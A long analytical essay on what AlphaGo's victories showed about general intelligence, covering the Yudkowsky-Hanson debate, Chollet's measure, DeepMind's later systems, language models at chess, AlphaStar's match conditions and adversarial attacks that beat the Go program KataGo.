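Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the subject in October 2017, after AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) wrote that on Hanson's view, accumulated human knowledge and a market full of specialised components should prevent any one laboratory from pulling far ahead. Yet one laboratory, he argued, had built a program that used none of the centuries of human Go knowledge, had a simpler design than its predecessors and played better. He granted that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", and admitted that he would not have predicted it and would have lost money betting against how fast it would improve.

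Hanson replied that programmers had long had simple tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of many tools, and that one more tool is little evidence of whether that will change. He thought neither view could easily be proven wrong.

Yudkowsky and Hanson both accepted what AlphaGo could do, but disagreed about whether general ability will resemble Go, where one good learning method was enough, or an economy, where people depend on an enormous amount of detail. AlphaGo Zero is some evidence for Yudkowsky, because Go had been a plausible example of a field where inherited expertise was indispensable, and the program did without it. The evidence isn't strong, because the rules of Go are complete, so a program can produce all the experience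 it needs by playing itself. It can't learn the customs of an industry or the side effects of a drug that way. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of both men's predictions, concludes that Hanson probably did a little better, but that verdict covers the whole debate and doesn't settle who was right about Go.

### General methods and general systems

On the eve of the Seoul match, Brundage drew the most useful distinction in this dispute. He wrote that researchers had made progress with general methods for building narrow systems, and that this need not mean much progress towards building general systems.

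A general training method can produce programs that each do only one thing. DeepMind used the same DQN training procedure for dozens of Atari games, but it trained a separate network on each, and a network that had learned one game could not play another. AlphaGo's methods might have been equally general, and some of the components certainly were, since researchers had already applied deep reinforcement learning to robots and dialogue. But the program that beat Fan played only Go. Brundage thought a general system would need, among other things, transfer learning, in which what a system learns on one task helps it with another. He thought transfer learning had "yet to have its Atari/AlphaGo moment".

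Even a general method needs a way to practise each task and a way to tell success from failure. The rules of Go provide both, but for other tasks somebody has to supply them. This complicates the argument that a general method is enough because a company could run it a thousand times and have experts at a thousand tasks.

Gary Marcus's doubts about transfer are mostly about the gap between games and the real world. *Gary Marcus is skeptical of AI, however...we need a new funding paradigm* (2017) reproduces a passage from July 2017 in which he granted that AI had mastered chess, Go, "Jeopardy" and poker. He wrote that it still struggled in the real world, where robots fell over while opening doors and prototype driverless cars often needed human help. A robot can't practise on ten million doors as easily as a program can play ten million games, and opening a door doesn't produce a final score.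 Marcus also wrote that no machine could reliably read at the level of a sixth grader. Language models have since made that example outdated, but they learned to read mainly from huge amounts of text, so their success doesn't show that skill at Go transfers.

The computer scientist Michael Nielsen, in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, was more hopeful after the Seoul match. He conceded that Deep Blue's technology had proved useful for chess and little else, but he expected AlphaGo's to have far-reaching consequences because the program captured elements of human intuition.

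### Skill bought with practice

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, gave the sceptics a more exact argument in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He objected to measuring intelligence by skill at any fixed task, because developers can make a program as skilled as they like by building in knowledge of the task or giving it unlimited practice. The program's score is then a poor guide to how well it would cope with something new.

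People treat chess skill as a sign of intelligence because nobody is born knowing chess, and a human player has time for only so many games. Someone who becomes strong on that budget must be good at learning. Without a budget, the inference fails. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills over some range of tasks. Without the weights that he gives to different tasks and ways of learning them, his formula is roughly

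$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are what the learner knows about the task at the start, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations it must eventually handle go beyond what it has practised.

Suppose two programs reach the same strength at a game, with the same generalisation difficulty and one unit of priors each. If one needed 9 units of experience and the other 999, the denominators are 10 and 1,000. The first program therefore counts as a hundred times more intelligent at this task, even though a match between them would end in a draw.

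Hassabis says AlphaGo needed millions of games where a person needs thousands, so it practised perhaps a thousand times as much. The true ratio under Chollet's formula is harder to work out, because human beginners already have a childhood's experience of space, objects and planning, as well as whatever abilities evolution gave them, and nobody knows how to measure these in the same units as games of Go. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying what matters than for calculating a result.

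AlphaGo generalised very well from some Go positions to others, rather than merely remembering its practice. A program with unlimited experience could store the right move for every position without generalising at all, but Go has far too many positions for that. Most positions in the middle of the games against Fan must have been new to AlphaGo. Chollet's argument concerns ability outside Go, which the match did not test.

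It is unclear whether Chollet's measure should apply to the finished AlphaGo or to the procedure that trained it. The finished program did not learn during a match. DeepMind's training procedure had done the learning, and DeepMind could run it again on another game. If any part of the project had general ability, it was the procedure together with the people adjusting it. People who only want a task done may also not care how much practice it took. A company that could cheaply buy superhuman skill at every job would change the world even if its programs scored low on Chollet's measure. But that again depends on having a way to practise every job.

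### The charge of moving the goalposts

Defenders of AI often complain that as soon as a program can do something, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. *Happy Deep Blue Day* (2006), a blog post celebrating the anniversary of Kasparov's defeat, calls AI a vanishing science for this reason. Researchers joke that AI stands for "Almost Implemented". McDermott (1997) told his students in 1996 that computers would not challenge the best human players for many years. After Deep Blue proved him wrong, he noted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that many people were "rushing to assure us" that it was not actually intelligent. In *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, van Gelder (1997) observed that people lose to pocket chess machines and arcade games so often that they no longer notice.

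In February 1996, before Deep Blue had won a match, Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster in California, made the complaint to the New York Times, asking "what's the new arbitrary measure?" He suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without getting an audit.

The sceptics answer that each win taught people something about the task. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo starts from the premise that AI has met several grand challenges, including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected. If so, it is reasonable to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence, and doing so doesn't change the definition of intelligence. Similarly, a four-minute mile is good evidence that a runner has a strong heart, but no evidence that a motorcycle has one.

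But if a sceptic decides that a task never needed intelligence whenever a machine learns to do it, no achievement could count against the sceptic's view. The view is easier to judge if the sceptic named a test beforehand. Hofstadter did, and he openly admitted it when the result went against him, though he changed his opinion of chess rather than of the machine. (The title of a LessWrong discussion, *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, suggests that he later revised his opinion of the machines too.) Before AlphaGo played Fan, a contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) dismissed chess as narrow engineering. The contributor asked instead for a machine that could plot a military campaign from what it had read, write an essay good enough for a freshman composition class, or pass an eighth-grade science exam. That person could consistently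 dismiss the Go result as well, but would have to explain any continued scepticism now that machines can write the essay and pass the exam.

Believers in machine intelligence have also changed their standards. In 1958 Simon and his colleagues wanted a chess program that won for humanlike reasons, but in 1996 he counted Deep Blue as a thinker even though it relied far more on brute force than he had expected.

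The rule for weighing evidence makes it clearer what the two sides disagree about. Let *G* be the claim that a program's method has general ability. Then

$$\text{odds of } G \text{ after the win} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{win if } G)}{P(\text{win if not } G)}$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a program has general ability. If a win is ten times as likely with general ability as without it, winning raises that chance to 71%. If a win is only 1.2 times as likely, the chance rises to 23%. In 1979, Hofstadter thought a narrow program had almost no chance of beating everyone at chess, so for him a win would have been overwhelming evidence of general ability. Deep Blue showed that a narrow program could do it, and after that such a win was almost no evidence of general ability. Sceptics who revise their estimate of a narrow program's chances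 after examining how the program won are learning from the result, but revising it without looking is moving the goalposts.

In January 2016, it was uncertain how likely a program without general intelligence was to win at Go. Decades of failure with hand-written rules made it reasonable to think that a program would need a powerful way of learning, and AlphaGo had one. Its win was a fair reason to think more highly of neural networks, as Yudkowsky did, but it was weak evidence that AlphaGo itself had general intelligence, since the program clearly did nothing but play Go.

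Other experiments could distinguish between the two views in a way that more wins at Go could not. One is to use McCarthy's wide board, or make any other rule change that a person would easily adapt to, without giving the program time to retrain. Another is to train a program on Go and see whether it learns chess faster than an untrained copy does. Researchers could also run the whole procedure on problems without fixed rules or a clear winner, and record how much the programmers had to redo. DeepMind's paper on the Fan Hui match was about Go and reported none of these experiments.

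## What the methods of AlphaGo achieved outside Go

Over the following decade, DeepMind tried AlphaGo's methods on other board games, then video games, and then problems that aren't games. In 2016, Silver and Hassabis could only hope that the methods would carry over, and Brundage worried about how much programmers would have to redo for each new problem. The later programs give fairly good evidence on both points.

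In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, describes AlphaGo's successors as programs that each did without something the previous one had needed.

### Without human games, without Go, without the rules

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, did without the human games. It began with a network that knew nothing and a tree search guided by that network. After each practice game, the training procedure adjusted the network to reduce this error:

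$$\text{error} = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

Here *z* is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and *v* is the result the network predicted. For each possible move *a*, *p* is the network's probability and π is the share of the search's visits that went to that move. The first part of the error shrinks as the network gets better at predicting the winner, and the second shrinks as its probabilities approach the search's visit shares. DeepMind's full formula also has a term that keeps the network's weights small.

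Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.1, but the search looks ahead and devotes 60% of its visits to that move. Training then raises the network's probability towards 0.6. The next search starts from a better guess, so it can find still better moves for the network to learn from.

SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo* reports that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol 100 games to nil. By the 5% rule, that score implies a lead of at least 600 Elo points.

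AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017 and described fully in a paper a year later, used nearly the same procedure for chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. DeepMind stopped training on rotated and reflected copies of each position, a technique that works only in Go. The programmers still supplied the rules of each game and a way to represent its board. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after about four hours of training. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate the practice games, which would have taken one chip more than two years.

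DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network from scratch for each game, and the one that played chess could not play Go. AlphaZero is therefore a very good example of what Brundage called a general method for building narrow systems. It also partly answers his objection about effort, since the move from Go to chess required only small changes. Some accounts make AlphaZero more general than it was. Znews' *AI làm chao đảo bàn cờ vây*, for example, says that it transferred what it had learned from Go to chess, and credits its successor, MuZero, with transfer learning.

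To look ahead, AlphaZero needed a simulator, supplied by its programmers, that computed the position each move would lead to. MuZero (2020) replaced the simulator in its search with a model it had learned. One network turned the current position into a list of numbers, a second predicted how the list would change after a move, and a third used the list to predict good moves and the likely result. The search used only these predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and also learned 57 Atari games, again without a simulator to search with.

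Although MuZero was not programmed with the rules, it still received the score and the legal moves in the current position from the game. Doing without programmed rules matters most outside games, where people seldom have a complete set of rules to program.

### Other problems turned into games

DeepMind applied MuZero to video compression at YouTube. Compressing a video involves choosing how much detail to keep in each frame without making the file too big. This task has no opponent and no winner, so DeepMind counted each attempt as a win or a loss against the program's own past performance. Dean puts the improvement at about 4%, and gives a similar figure for a version that allocated memory on computer chips. Gains of that size are worth a lot of money to a company as big as Google, but they are much smaller than AlphaGo's lead over earlier Go programs.

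Methods tailored to one problem did better. Dean puts the gains at 5 to 30% for a group of such systems, including AlphaDev, which found faster ways to sort lists, and AlphaTensor, which looked for faster ways to multiply matrices.

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. The ordinary method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method twice reduces the number needed for two 4×4 matrices from 64 to 49.

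AlphaTensor (2022) treats the search for matrix multiplication methods as a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional table of numbers representing the part of the answer still to be calculated. Each move adds one multiplication to the method and subtracts its contribution from the table. The game ends when the table contains only zeros, and fewer moves earn a better score. A network proposes moves and estimates how many more are needed, and a tree search looks ahead, as in AlphaZero.

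For 4×4 matrices, AlphaTensor found a method that uses 47 multiplications, though it works only in arithmetic with just 0 and 1. The saving grows when the method is repeated on larger matrices. At 64×64, it takes 47³ = 103,823 multiplications, about 12% fewer than the 49³ = 117,649 of the earlier method. AlphaTensor also found improvements for ordinary numbers at some other sizes. Within a week, two mathematicians in Austria had beaten its new record for 5×5 matrices by one multiplication. Even so, AlphaTensor had produced new mathematics on a problem people had worked on for over fifty years, without relying on human examples of good play.

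### A proof as a game

Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, called AlphaProof "the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture" in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), a retrospective for the tenth anniversary of the Seoul match. AlphaProof proves mathematical statements in Lean, a computer language in which a program can check every step of a proof.

The position in this game is the list of statements that remain to be proved. A move is a command in Lean, such as one to simplify an expression or to argue by induction. Lean either rejects the command or returns a new list, and the program wins when the list is empty. There is no opponent, but unlike a move in Go, a move can split one statement into several that must all be proved. Induction, for example, splits a statement about all whole numbers into one about the first number and one about the step from each number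 to the next. The search judges such a move by the harder part.

A Go program can practise against itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is. AlphaProof needed another source of suitably difficult problems. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into some 80 million statements in Lean. Many translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still practise proving or disproving them.

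In July 2024 DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school pupils. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and another program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point below gold, although VietNamNet's *10 năm AlphaGo* credits AlphaProof with gold. *Nature* published the full account in November 2025.

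The programs had easier conditions than the human contestants in two ways. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the programs took up to three days on a problem, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated variations and trained on them before returning to the original.

AlphaProof is the strongest evidence that AlphaGo's methods work outside games. Most of the sceptics of 2016 would not have expected a Go program's training procedure to help with mathematics. But Lean, the formal language AlphaProof uses for its proofs, resembles the rules of Go in that it defines the legal moves and provides an infallible check at the end. The result therefore doesn't show what the method could do for problems whose answers can't be checked automatically.

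A general model also soon overtook it. In 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini language model reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Hassabis says this model used "an approach inspired by AlphaGo".

### AlphaFold and the family name

Hassabis's retrospective also presents AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, as a result of the confidence that AlphaGo gave DeepMind. AlphaFold 2 (2020) is probably the company's most useful achievement, and it earned Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaGo may well have helped pay for it and attract the people who built it. But AlphaFold learned from proteins whose shapes biologists had already measured, and it didn't use AlphaGo's self-play or tree search.

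Dean concludes that neither AlphaFold nor AlphaEvolve, a system that discovers algorithms, is conceptually derived from AlphaGo. Hassabis disagrees about AlphaEvolve, comparing its search through computer code to AlphaGo's search for a move. The table separates the two ingredients people usually mean by AlphaGo's method.

| System | Trains a network on the scores of its own attempts | Tree search guided by a network |
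|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | yes | yes |
| AlphaDev | yes | yes |
| AlphaProof | yes | yes |
| AlphaChip (layout of computer chips) | yes | no |
| AlphaEvolve | no | no |
| AlphaFold 2 | no | no |

AlphaEvolve has a language model rewrite programs, scores the results automatically, and keeps the best for further rewriting. It loosely resembles AlphaGo, since a neural network proposes options and a separate process checks them. In 2025 it found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, making progress on the problem AlphaTensor had worked on, but with a different method. Dean counts AlphaChip as a successor to AlphaGo, which is reasonable if learning by trial and error is enough to qualify, but AlphaChip used no tree search.

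Hassabis also lists better weather prediction among DeepMind's successes. Weather prediction is close to the climate modelling that he and Silver mentioned in 2016, but DeepMind's forecasting programs learned from decades of weather records, so they don't fulfil the hope that AlphaGo's methods in particular would help. It is also hard to say how often those methods fail, because DeepMind published the problems on which they worked, and nobody outside the company knows how many others it tried.

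### The claimed line to reasoning models

A bolder claim became common around the tenth anniversary. ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’* said in its headline that AlphaGo "paved the way for the generative AI revolution". Hassabis was more careful, writing that the latest Gemini models use "some of the techniques" from AlphaGo and AlphaZero to think and reason, though he didn't say which techniques.

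Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers first pretrain a language model by having it predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. They then train it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. According to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, this second stage became standard in 2025, and models developed strategies that "look like 'reasoning' to humans" without anyone teaching them directly (quoted in Willison, 2025).

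One common version of the method is much the same as the one DeepMind used earlier in the self-play stage of AlphaGo's training. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, for an average score of 0.25. Training then makes each correct attempt more probable, with a strength of 0.75 (1 minus the average), and each wrong attempt less probable, with a strength of 0.25.

Both kinds of system also improve when they use more computation to reach an answer. AlphaGo searched more positions, and reasoning models write longer chains of steps or try several approaches. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026) argue that developers can push this approach much further. The slides quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who named search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

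Most reasoning models write one token after another rather than searching a tree. They may abandon an approach and start again, but no separate procedure records the alternatives and compares them. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, reported in 2025 that it had tried AlphaGo's kind of search and could not make it work at scale. A text can continue in vastly more ways than the few hundred legal moves available to a Go player, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a network to judge a half-finished argument.

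The larger difference is that a language model is pretrained on text about almost every subject before reinforcement learning begins, whereas AlphaGo's human games covered only Go. In the essay *The Second Half*, Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, says that reinforcement learning "finally works and generalizes", and he gives much of the credit to knowledge from pretraining. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but no one has removed human data from the training of language models. Even DeepSeek's R1-Zero, so named because it skipped the usual training on worked examples, began as a model pretrained on human text.

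虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese commentary published when Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August, goes further. It argues that DeepMind's reinforcement learning lost to OpenAI's language models as a route to general AI, until developers combined the two by training language models on human ratings of their answers. This account is somewhat too neat, since it also wrongly counts the first AlphaFold as a success of reinforcement learning. But the order of events supports its main point. Language models could write essays and computer programs before developers made reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers a standard stage of training.

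Sharing methods with AlphaGo is also weak evidence that a later system descended from it. The rule that makes successful moves more probable dates from 1992, and researchers could have applied it to language models without AlphaGo. Chris Maddison, an early member of the AlphaGo team, told VietNamNet's source that the core technology of today's language models is unchanged, but he was referring to neural networks. By that standard, AlphaFold and nearly everything else in modern AI would also descend from AlphaGo. AlphaGo probably did persuade many people that reinforcement learning with large networks was worth the money. Hassabis is well placed to know what Gemini's developers borrowed, but he also had an interest in presenting his company's most famous success as the start of its current products.

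### Graepel's objection

Thore Graepel, another member of the AlphaGo team, argues in an article for *MIT Technology Review* that language models lack the most important part of AlphaGo. 新浪科技's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) summarises the article in Chinese.

Graepel's main example is move 37 of the second game against Lee, a black stone on the fifth line that commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo's policy network put the chance that a strong human would play there at about one in 10,000. The program chose the move because its search examined what would follow and rated the result highly. Graepel compares the network to quick intuition and the search to slow deliberation, and argues that language models have only the intuition. In his view, writing out intermediate steps just runs the same intuition for longer. He adds that such a model keeps no explicit record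 of beliefs and confidence levels, and that the steps it writes down may not be how it reached its answer. That last point is disputed, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as far from settled.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied that people fail these tests too, since they can't inspect their beliefs either and often make up reasons afterwards. Graepel answered that people reason badly without help, better with pen and paper, and well only when they follow the scientific method. Duvenaud then asked whether giving language models similar tools would be enough, and suspected that Graepel planned to do this. Graepel had left DeepMind to start a company that builds reasoning systems, so he also has a commercial interest in the question.

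AlphaGo Zero offers some evidence on whether intuition can replace search. In DeepMind's 2017 ratings, its network scored 3,055 when it played without looking ahead, close to the 3,144 of the complete program that beat Fan. With search, the same program scored 5,185. Graepel is right that search added an enormous amount in Go, but training also put much of what search discovers into the network, so the boundary between his two kinds of thinking shifts as a network learns. The network learned from the results of a search, though, and most language models are not trained that way.

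### General models at the chessboard

Reasoning models use some of AlphaGo's methods, but for a long time they played board games badly, which suggests that they did not inherit its abilities. The published tests mostly use chess. In an example game on a website by Saplin, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, only drew after 200 moves against a player that chose its moves at random.

Reasoning models did better. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested several against a chess program set to different strengths, and the best, OpenAI's o3 at its low setting, reached a rating of about 758. Mac Hack's first provisional rating, in 1967, was 1,239. The two rating scales aren't quite the same, but if they were, o3 would have scored about 6% against Mac Hack. Stockfish had recently passed 3,700, according to Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE*.

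In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, launched Game Arena, where language models play each other. Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* quotes Hassabis as saying that they play "not very well atm!" The models had to play from text alone, with no chess software and nothing to check that their moves were legal. o3 won the opening exhibition among eight models. Chessdom reports that the organisers based their ranking on more than 40 games for each pair, a much better sample than a knockout provides, though fewer than the hundred or more announced in Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*.

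By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Game Arena's chess ranking. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, reported a significant improvement over the previous Gemini models and wrote that language models play by pattern recognition, not by the huge calculations of an engine. The ranking compares language models only with each other, so it doesn't show how they would do against people. Game Arena also added poker and the bluffing game Werewolf, because people rarely make decisions with all the information that a chess player has.

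Part of the weakness lay in how the models wrote their replies rather than in their strategy. In *ChessArena* (2025), when o3 had no list of legal moves, the testers' software could not read a move in 51% of its replies, while only 1.6% contained an illegal one. The researchers also improved a small model by training it on chess, and it came fifth in their table, ahead of some much larger general models. Without the list of legal moves, though, 31% of its moves were illegal and it fell to 28th. First place went to Maia-1100, a specialised network that imitates amateurs of modest strength.

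In October 2026 a group at Princeton released Queen, a language model that plays chess at an Elo rating of 2,697, a grandmaster's level. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) explains that Queen contains a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. That network alone rates 2,987. Without it, the language model rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Queen can explain its moves in words, which AlphaZero could not, but its strength at chess comes from the Leela network.

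AlphaZero could beat anyone at chess but do nothing outside board games, although Newell, Shaw and Simon had expected a strong chess program to have wider abilities too. Conversely, o3 had fairly broad abilities, such as writing computer programs and answering questions on most subjects, but played chess like a weak amateur.

Chess can still be a useful measure of language models. *LLM CHESS* found that the better reasoning models also played better, and their developers had mostly not trained them to win at chess, so improvement there may reflect broader progress. That inference would be weaker if a developer trained a model on millions of games to raise its ranking. The ratings from 2025 are also a poor guide to models released since. Outside a test that forbids tools, a language model that can run other programs doesn't need to play well itself, because it can pass the position to Stockfish.

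## How match conditions and hidden weaknesses limit what a win shows

The result of a match between a program and a person depends on the rules, just as a language model's chess results depend on whether it may use Stockfish. A score such as 5–0 shows neither the rules nor how the program would do against someone who had looked for its weaknesses.

### AlphaStar's ten wins and one loss

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Each player sees only what their own units can see. Players also choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with different units. Professionals tend to specialise in one race.

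In January 2019 DeepMind presented ten recorded games in which its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. MaNa then played one more game, live, and won.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) called the program the first AI to defeat a top professional and said the matches had no game restrictions. DeepMind had not simplified the game, but every match was Protoss against Protoss on the same map, the only matchup and map AlphaStar had trained for.

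AlphaStar also had a wider view of the game than its human opponents. A person sees only one part of the map in detail and has to move a camera to look elsewhere, so they can't watch everything at once. In the ten recorded games, AlphaStar received a list of all visible units wherever they were. DeepMind argued that this mattered little because the program switched its focus about 30 times a minute, much as the professionals did. But according to The Verge Today's *Google deepmind ai starcraft 2 victory*, AlphaStar expertly controlled units in three places at once, which the commentators said no human could do.

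DeepMind also pointed out that AlphaStar averaged only 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Five days later it clarified that rapidly repeating keys had inflated TLO's figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either man's. An average over a whole game is a poor measure of speed if a few seconds of very fast control can decide a battle.

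For the live game, DeepMind used a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report from the StarCraft community, says that MaNa won this game by scouting carefully and building an army that overpowered the program's favourite unit. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* concludes that AlphaStar lost as soon as DeepMind took away one of its superhuman advantages.

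More than the camera had changed. The new version was a prototype trained for seven days, while the earlier ones came from a fourteen-day run. MaNa had also already played AlphaStar five times. And this was a single game, and even a program that beats MaNa 80% of the time would lose one game in five.

DeepMind thought the camera hardly mattered, because its internal ratings put the two kinds of AlphaStar almost level. These ratings came from games between programs, so they have the same drawback as AlphaGo's. A later experiment suggests that the wider view did help. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues compared networks that had only learned to imitate people. Networks with the whole-map view beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 96% of the time, while those with a camera beat it 87% of the time. By the Elo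 formula, that difference is worth about 220 points, although further training may have narrowed it.

The ten wins were also spread over ten different versions of AlphaStar, which preferred different strategies. MaNa lost to five of them and never had a rematch against any of those five, so he could make only limited use of what he learned from one game in the next.

### The Fan Hui dispute again

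The Verge Today noted that neither TLO nor MaNa was a world-champion-level player. TLO also specialized in Zerg but had to play Protoss, though DeepMind considered him good enough with Protoss for Grandmaster, the game's highest league. MaNa was a better test because DeepMind placed him among the ten strongest Protoss players, far closer to the top than Fan Hui was in Go.

The reply, also familiar from Go, was that professionals are so close in strength that a program able to beat one should need only more training to beat the rest. AlphaGo's quick progress from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee Sedol gave people some reason to expect the same again.

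The next public evidence came in October 2019. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019) describes a version that played on the game's official server, using all three races and whatever maps the server selected. It had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, where selecting a unit and ordering it to attack a target counted as one action. TLO helped set these limits and thought that they made the games feel fair. (He is also one of the authors of the *Nature* paper, so he was not an outside judge.)

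With each StarCraft II race, the final version of AlphaStar played 30 games, starting from the rating an earlier version had earned over 60 games. It reached 6,275 points with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. Vinyals and colleagues report that these ratings put it at Grandmaster level and above 99.8% of ranked players.

AlphaStar was still extremely good when it had to play more like a person, which largely answers the complaint about conditions. The complaint about opponents remains, because among 100,000 ranked players, 200 would be above the 99.8% mark, including the best professionals. The Protoss rating was also well below the 7,000 or more that DeepMind had estimated for the version MaNa beat in January. The versions and their limits differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the earlier estimate was probably too generous.

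AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents couldn't prepare for it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore did not directly measure how well people could exploit the program by playing it repeatedly. MaNa said that, as a professional, he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, did face opponents who could play against it repeatedly. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, report that it first played under heavy restrictions, such as delivery units that opponents couldn't kill and a reduced choice of characters. OpenAI dropped most of these restrictions, though not the limit on characters, before the program lost to professionals in 2018. In April 2019 the program beat OG, the world champions.

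OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. The program won 99.4% of its competitive games, but one team beat it ten times in a row. If every team had had a 0.6% chance of winning each game, ten straight wins would have been practically impossible. Either that team was far better than the others or it had found a tactic that kept working.

### A Go program that beats professionals and loses to novices

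AlphaGo's successors learned by self-play, but DeepMind's work on StarCraft had already given some reason to doubt that a program will find its own weaknesses by playing itself millions of times. In one experiment, Vinyals and colleagues compared plain self-play with a mixture in which the program also practised against its own past versions, especially the ones that gave it trouble. The two methods produced nearly equal ratings, 1,519 and 1,540. But against the past version that each did worst against, the self-play program won only 46% of its games on average, and the other won 71%. A rating averages over opponents, so it can stay high while the program forgets how to beat some of them.

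In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) deliberately looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained a second program, the adversary, against fixed copies of KataGo that did not learn from their losses, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversary began to win. The adversary learned only from its own moves. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

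The first adversary won through a scoring technicality. KataGo played by computer rules under which a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The adversary left such stones on the board and got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Two people finishing a friendly game would have agreed that the stones were dead. The adversary beat KataGo 99.9% of the time when KataGo did not search ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

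They repeated the training against this repaired version, and the new adversary found a real weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo seems unable to detect the danger to the ring. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, where a visit is one exploration of the search tree. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at that setting is much stronger than the best humans. Raising the number to ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, made the attack harder, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

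The adversary plays Go badly. Tony Wang, who describes himself as a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Yet its 97.3% score against KataGo implies a lead of about 620 Elo points, which would make it far stronger than any human player if odds multiplied as the rating formula assumes. Elo ratings can't represent a cycle in which a novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat novices. The ratings work only if players win by being generally better, and the adversary wins by exploiting one weakness in one kind of opponent.

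### Kellin Pelrine's fourteen wins

People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported in 2023 that he won 14 of 15 games.

*Human games*, a page on the researchers' website, identifies Pelrine's opponent as JBXKata005, a bot that used a customised KataGo and was the strongest then available on the KGS server. In the one game he lost, Pelrine still captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won a game after giving the bot nine handicap stones, as many as MoGo needed to beat a professional in 2008. The attack also worked against Leela Zero, another strong program, in six of nine games.

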